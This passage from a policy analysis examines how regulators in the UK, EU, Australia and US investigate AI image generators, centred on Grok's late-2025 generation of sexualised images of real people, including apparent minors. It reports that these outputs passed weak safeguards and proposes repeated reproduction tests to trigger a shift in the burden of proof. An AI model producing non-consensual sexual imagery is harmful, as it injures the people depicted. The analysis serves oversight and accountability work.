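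The main weakness of Ofcom's powers is the scope of the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act covers AI-generated images if users can share them with one another on the service, if they appear in search results, or if they are pornographic. The Act may not apply if a chatbot makes an illegal image in a private conversation. For pornographic images, the duty is to check users' ages, which does not protect the person depicted. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images.

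In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a binding information request (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom didn't need the provider's answer because anyone who opens a website can see that it has no age check, but it would need an answer to assess hidden safeguards. A company that expects its records to lead to a £700,000 fine would rather pay £30,000 than hand them over. The EU's daily penalties address this problem better because the total keeps growing until the company responds.

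Australia's eSafety Commissioner enforces the industry standard that requires high-impact image services to test and adjust their models. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million on a company for a breach. The Commissioner can require a provider to report on how it complies, and can also order search engines to remove links to the worst material and app stores to remove apps that provide it.

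The United States has no federal authority that checks an image generator's safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the 48-hour removal rule. It could also argue that weak safeguards are an unfair business practice, but no specific duty supports that argument. State attorneys general can demand documents and sue under their own laws.

| Regulator | Largest fine | Other main powers | Main gap |
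|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Access to systems, repair orders, withdrawal, daily penalties | New to the task, with no fixed staffing |
| National authorities in the EU | The same | Undercover purchases, withdrawal, blocking as a last resort | Missing in some countries, with weaker access rights |
| Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of revenue | Tests on demand, court orders against payments and access | Many privately generated images fall outside the Act |
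| eSafety | A$49.5 million | Compliance reports, removal of links and apps | A provider can follow the process and still get poor results |
| US enforcers | Depends on the law | Subpoenas and court orders | No federal safeguards duty |

### What Grok produced

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the network by typing a few words to Grok, which its sister company xAI makes. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, users edited photographs of children to show them undressed and in sexualised positions, and some of the pictures showed children suffering physical harm. Grok often posted the result publicly beneath the victim's own photograph.

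Researchers could count the images because so many were public. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that more than half of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people who presented as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the youngest group included 18-year-olds, who are adults.

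The most quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days, and used AI to help classify them. About 65% were sexualised, which implies roughly three million in total. In the sample, 101 images appeared to show sexualised children, which scales up to about 23,000. Given sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before counting any mistakes about age. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women over nine days, and estimated at least 1.8 million.

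Vergnolle's claim that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images goes further than the evidence, because the number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH counted a broader category than the legal one. CCDH also didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many of the three million images were made without consent or from photographs that were already sexual. Many showed bikinis or underwear, which may fall outside the EU's new ban. The scale of the abuse was clearly enormous, but nobody outside the company knows how many images would have broken the rule that now applies.

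A regulator could find out by demanding the logs, which would link each output to its prompt and its original. The logs would also cover what people made privately in the Grok app, which none of these estimates includes.

X announced a block on sexualised edits of real people on 14 January, after its first restrictions on 9 January. Ofcom called the block a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

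### What each investigation could establish

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened its case on 12 January and sent binding information requests the following week. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal images, took proportionate steps to protect users and removed the images quickly. A failure to assess the risk may be the easiest breach to prove. The Online Safety Act requires a new risk assessment before a company makes a significant change to its service, and adding a button that lets anyone edit anyone else's photograph is surely such a change. If X had no assessment from before the launch, Ofcom could prove the breach from dates and documents, without generating any images.

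Answering the other questions requires evidence of how the service behaved. Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, a global regulation tracker. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates regularly, describes researchers using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices to record how the service worked in February and March. By then X had changed Grok twice, so the audit could test the repairs but not the product as it was in December. X could also read the public notice and prepare. For new compliance work from summer 2026, Ofcom's researchers may use accounts that a company can't trace to Ofcom, which is a clear improvement.

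Ofcom had issued no provisional finding by 14 October. It had found that some accounts of unverified age could access pornography in certain circumstances, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped the children's duties from the case without ruling on them so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It promised another update before the end of the year. The narrower case makes sense, but Ofcom could have started with it, because the pornography problem had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

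The European Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. X must assess systemic risks every year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, even though it was part of X's own service or a related system. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" and considered the risk under control. The reports look like strong evidence, and the Commission has had them all along. X might reply that Grok is a separate company's product, but that is hard to maintain when the Grok button was on X itself.

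Vergnolle also cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The team's small size would help show that X and xAI did not take a foreseeable danger seriously, but it doesn't prove that the filters were weak, since a company can buy good filters.

On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening its case on Grok, the Commission still had not decided it. This pace is normal under the Digital Services Act, though slow for victims. On the same day, the Commission announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements at Meta in a case it had opened in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in about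 September 2028. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Other investigators can examine questions that these two can't. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating both X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful images. Unlike Ofcom, it can therefore look at how xAI built Grok. Ireland's data protection authority began a similar inquiry two weeks later. In January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and in February, Paris prosecutors searched X's French offices.

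| Investigator | What it could establish | Best evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X failed to assess the risk or protect its users | Risk assessments with dates, removal records, test accounts | Can't examine image creation in the standalone Grok service |
| European Commission, platform rules | X ignored a systemic risk | Annual reports and internal documents | Long procedure and political pressure |
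| Data protection authorities | The companies misused people's photographs | Design records, prompts and uploads | A wholly invented child has no personal data |
| Paris prosecutors | Somebody committed a crime | Seized messages and witnesses | Proof of individual guilt |
| EU AI Office | Grok's present safeguards are inadequate | Fresh tests and current logs | The ban doesn't cover what happened before 2 December 2026 |

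The governments that blocked Grok acted fastest. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and both restored access within about three weeks, after receiving assurances from xAI. Blocking required almost no evidence and put pressure on the company, but it also cut off every lawful user, and xAI's assurances were no substitute for testing.

In March 2026 a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop Grok from digitally undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, had brought the case as an urgent civil claim. The judge needed only enough evidence for a temporary order, whereas a regulator that wants to impose a large fine has to build a case that can survive years of appeals. Regulators should separate these tasks by quickly ordering the company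 to fix its system and deciding on punishment later.

### Why the evidence gets old

Image services change faster than regulators can investigate them. In January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, which was a sensible first step. But documents alone don't let anyone rerun Grok as it was in December. A preservation order for an image service should also cover the model's weights, the filters and their settings, at least for the version in use on the day of the complaint.

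The AI Office and the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act both work for the Commission, but recital 32 of the European Union's regulation lets them use information from one law's proceedings under the other only if the company agrees. X could therefore refuse to let the AI Office use files it had already given to the Digital Services Act officials. The AI Office could demand the same files again under its own powers, which would take time but protect the company's right to know what it is accused of. A better rule would let one team reuse the other's evidence after telling the company and hearing its objections.

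Politics may also slow regulators down. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, two years after opening that case. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). But X is challenging the fine in court, and the US government has said it will support the challenge, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. This pressure gives officials a reason to proceed more carefully, but nobody outside the Commission can tell whether it has delayed the Grok case.

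### Action against nudification services

Regulators have had quicker results against small nudification services, which have few lawyers and no government backing. In September 2025, eSafety formally warned a British company whose nudification sites drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. Students had used the sites to make sexual images of their classmates. By late November the company had blocked Australian users. eSafety could rely on the industry standard, so it didn't have to prove that the company wanted its customers to abuse children.

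Ofcom fined another nudification company £50,000 that month because its site had no age checks, and £5,000 more for not answering an information request. The company had already blocked British users after the investigation began. Ofcom had to use a rule that didn't address the main harm, since an age check would have kept some teenagers out but still let an adult make a fake nude image of a colleague. Britain's new offence of supplying a nudification tool comes much closer to addressing that harm.

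In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By the middle of 2025, ten were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and leave the business. The city attorney relied on state laws against unfair competition, so a determined enforcer can do quite a lot without a special AI statute. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a company in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing Italian users' data through its nudification app.

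These results are real but limited to Australia. A British company that blocks Australians can still serve users elsewhere, and Australians can get around the block with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. An operator can also reopen under another name. To find out whether it reduced abuse, a regulator should therefore compare total visits to all services of this kind before and after it acts, instead of counting closed websites. It should also share its test records so that the authority in the operator's home country doesn't have to start again.

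Search engines can keep listing a site after it closes. When Shultz and colleagues searched for members of the European Parliament on deepfake sites, they found 26 whose names still appeared in search results for domains that no longer worked, for example because authorities had seized them. They recommend that search engines automatically remove all results for seized domains, which seems inexpensive and uncontroversial. They also found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which place links to AI-generation tools next to a politician's portrait or biography. Gateway sites don't make images, so the EU's ban, which covers AI systems, doesn't apply to them, even though they plainly bring customers to the tools.

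Reaching the operator is often the hardest part of enforcement. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and of most general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it doesn't require this of ordinary image app providers, so an authority may have nobody to send its decision to. Even a known foreign company can refuse to comply, as the American forum 4chan did when Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring an information request. 4chan also sued Ofcom in the United States.

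Legislators could require every image service that edits photographs of people to appoint a representative. Honest small firms would comply at some cost. The worst operators would ignore the rule, but their failure to comply would be easy to prove and would justify faster blocking. The authority could also act through payment firms, because a nudification app has to collect money from its customers. It should have to show a court its evidence before it cuts off payments, since a mistake could ruin a lawful business within weeks.

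### Who should have to prove that safeguards were adequate?

Under the EU's wording, the lack of adequate safeguards is part of the breach, so the authority has to prove it. EU case law makes this a little easier. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that one side's evidence can be strong enough to require an explanation from the other, and that without one a court may find the point proved. An authority that has reproduced a failure could use this reasoning against a provider that stays silent. But a provider that submits extensive policy documents has given some explanation, and the authority must then show why it is inadequate.

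Legislators could go further and shift the burden of proof to the provider once two teams have reproduced a failure. Suppose one team gets an image editor to undress consenting volunteers in 12 of 40 attempts, and a second team using the same method succeeds in 11 of 40. The authority would send its record to the provider, which would then have, say, 20 working days to show that its safeguards were more likely than not reasonable and adequate at the time of the tests. It could do this by showing that the method was new, that comparable services were equally vulnerable, that its own recent tests had covered all known methods, and that it fixed the fault within two days of learning of it.

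British workplace safety law has worked this way for half a century. If an employer exposes workers to a risk, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes the employer prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer had chosen to run the business and knew best what precautions had been practicable. Both points apply to a company that runs an image generator. The EU is moving in a similar direction for victims' claims. Its new directive on defective products covers software that goes on sale from 9 December 2026. If the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can rebut the presumption.

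A provider could fairly object that this makes it guilty until it proves itself innocent. A skilled team with enough time will find a weakness in almost any general image system, so an authority could make any company it disliked defend itself. A fine of 7% of turnover is severe enough that a human rights court might treat it as a criminal penalty, whatever the statute calls it. A small firm with excellent filters might also lose because its records were untidy.

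Enforcement could be arbitrary, but the trigger can limit that risk. The authority would have to show that a stated method works repeatedly on the live service, without significant modification, so a single image wouldn't be enough. It would also have to publish its criteria for choosing which services to test. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that human rights law allows a presumption against the accused if it stays within reasonable limits and leaves a genuine chance to rebut it. The provider would have to prove only that it took adequate precautions, not that its system never fails.

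The rule should apply only to repair orders and administrative fines. Prosecutors seeking a prison sentence should still bear the full burden of proof. A small firm should be able to rely on its supplier's tests for the parts it didn't change. For CSAM, only authorised testers could produce the trigger, so in a country without a testing exemption the rule would at first work only for intimate images of adults. To discourage overblocking, the authority could count excessive refusals of lawful requests against a provider when deciding whether its safeguards were reasonable.

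With those limits, shifting the burden seems fairer than the present arrangement. A careful provider's test records now mostly help the authority, but if the burden shifted after a reproduced failure, the provider could use them to defend itself. In the Grok case, X and xAI didn't explain to Reuters what they had changed between its journalists' two rounds of tests. If the tests had concerned images that the law prohibited, such a rule would have given the companies a few weeks to explain the changes or accept an order to repair the system.
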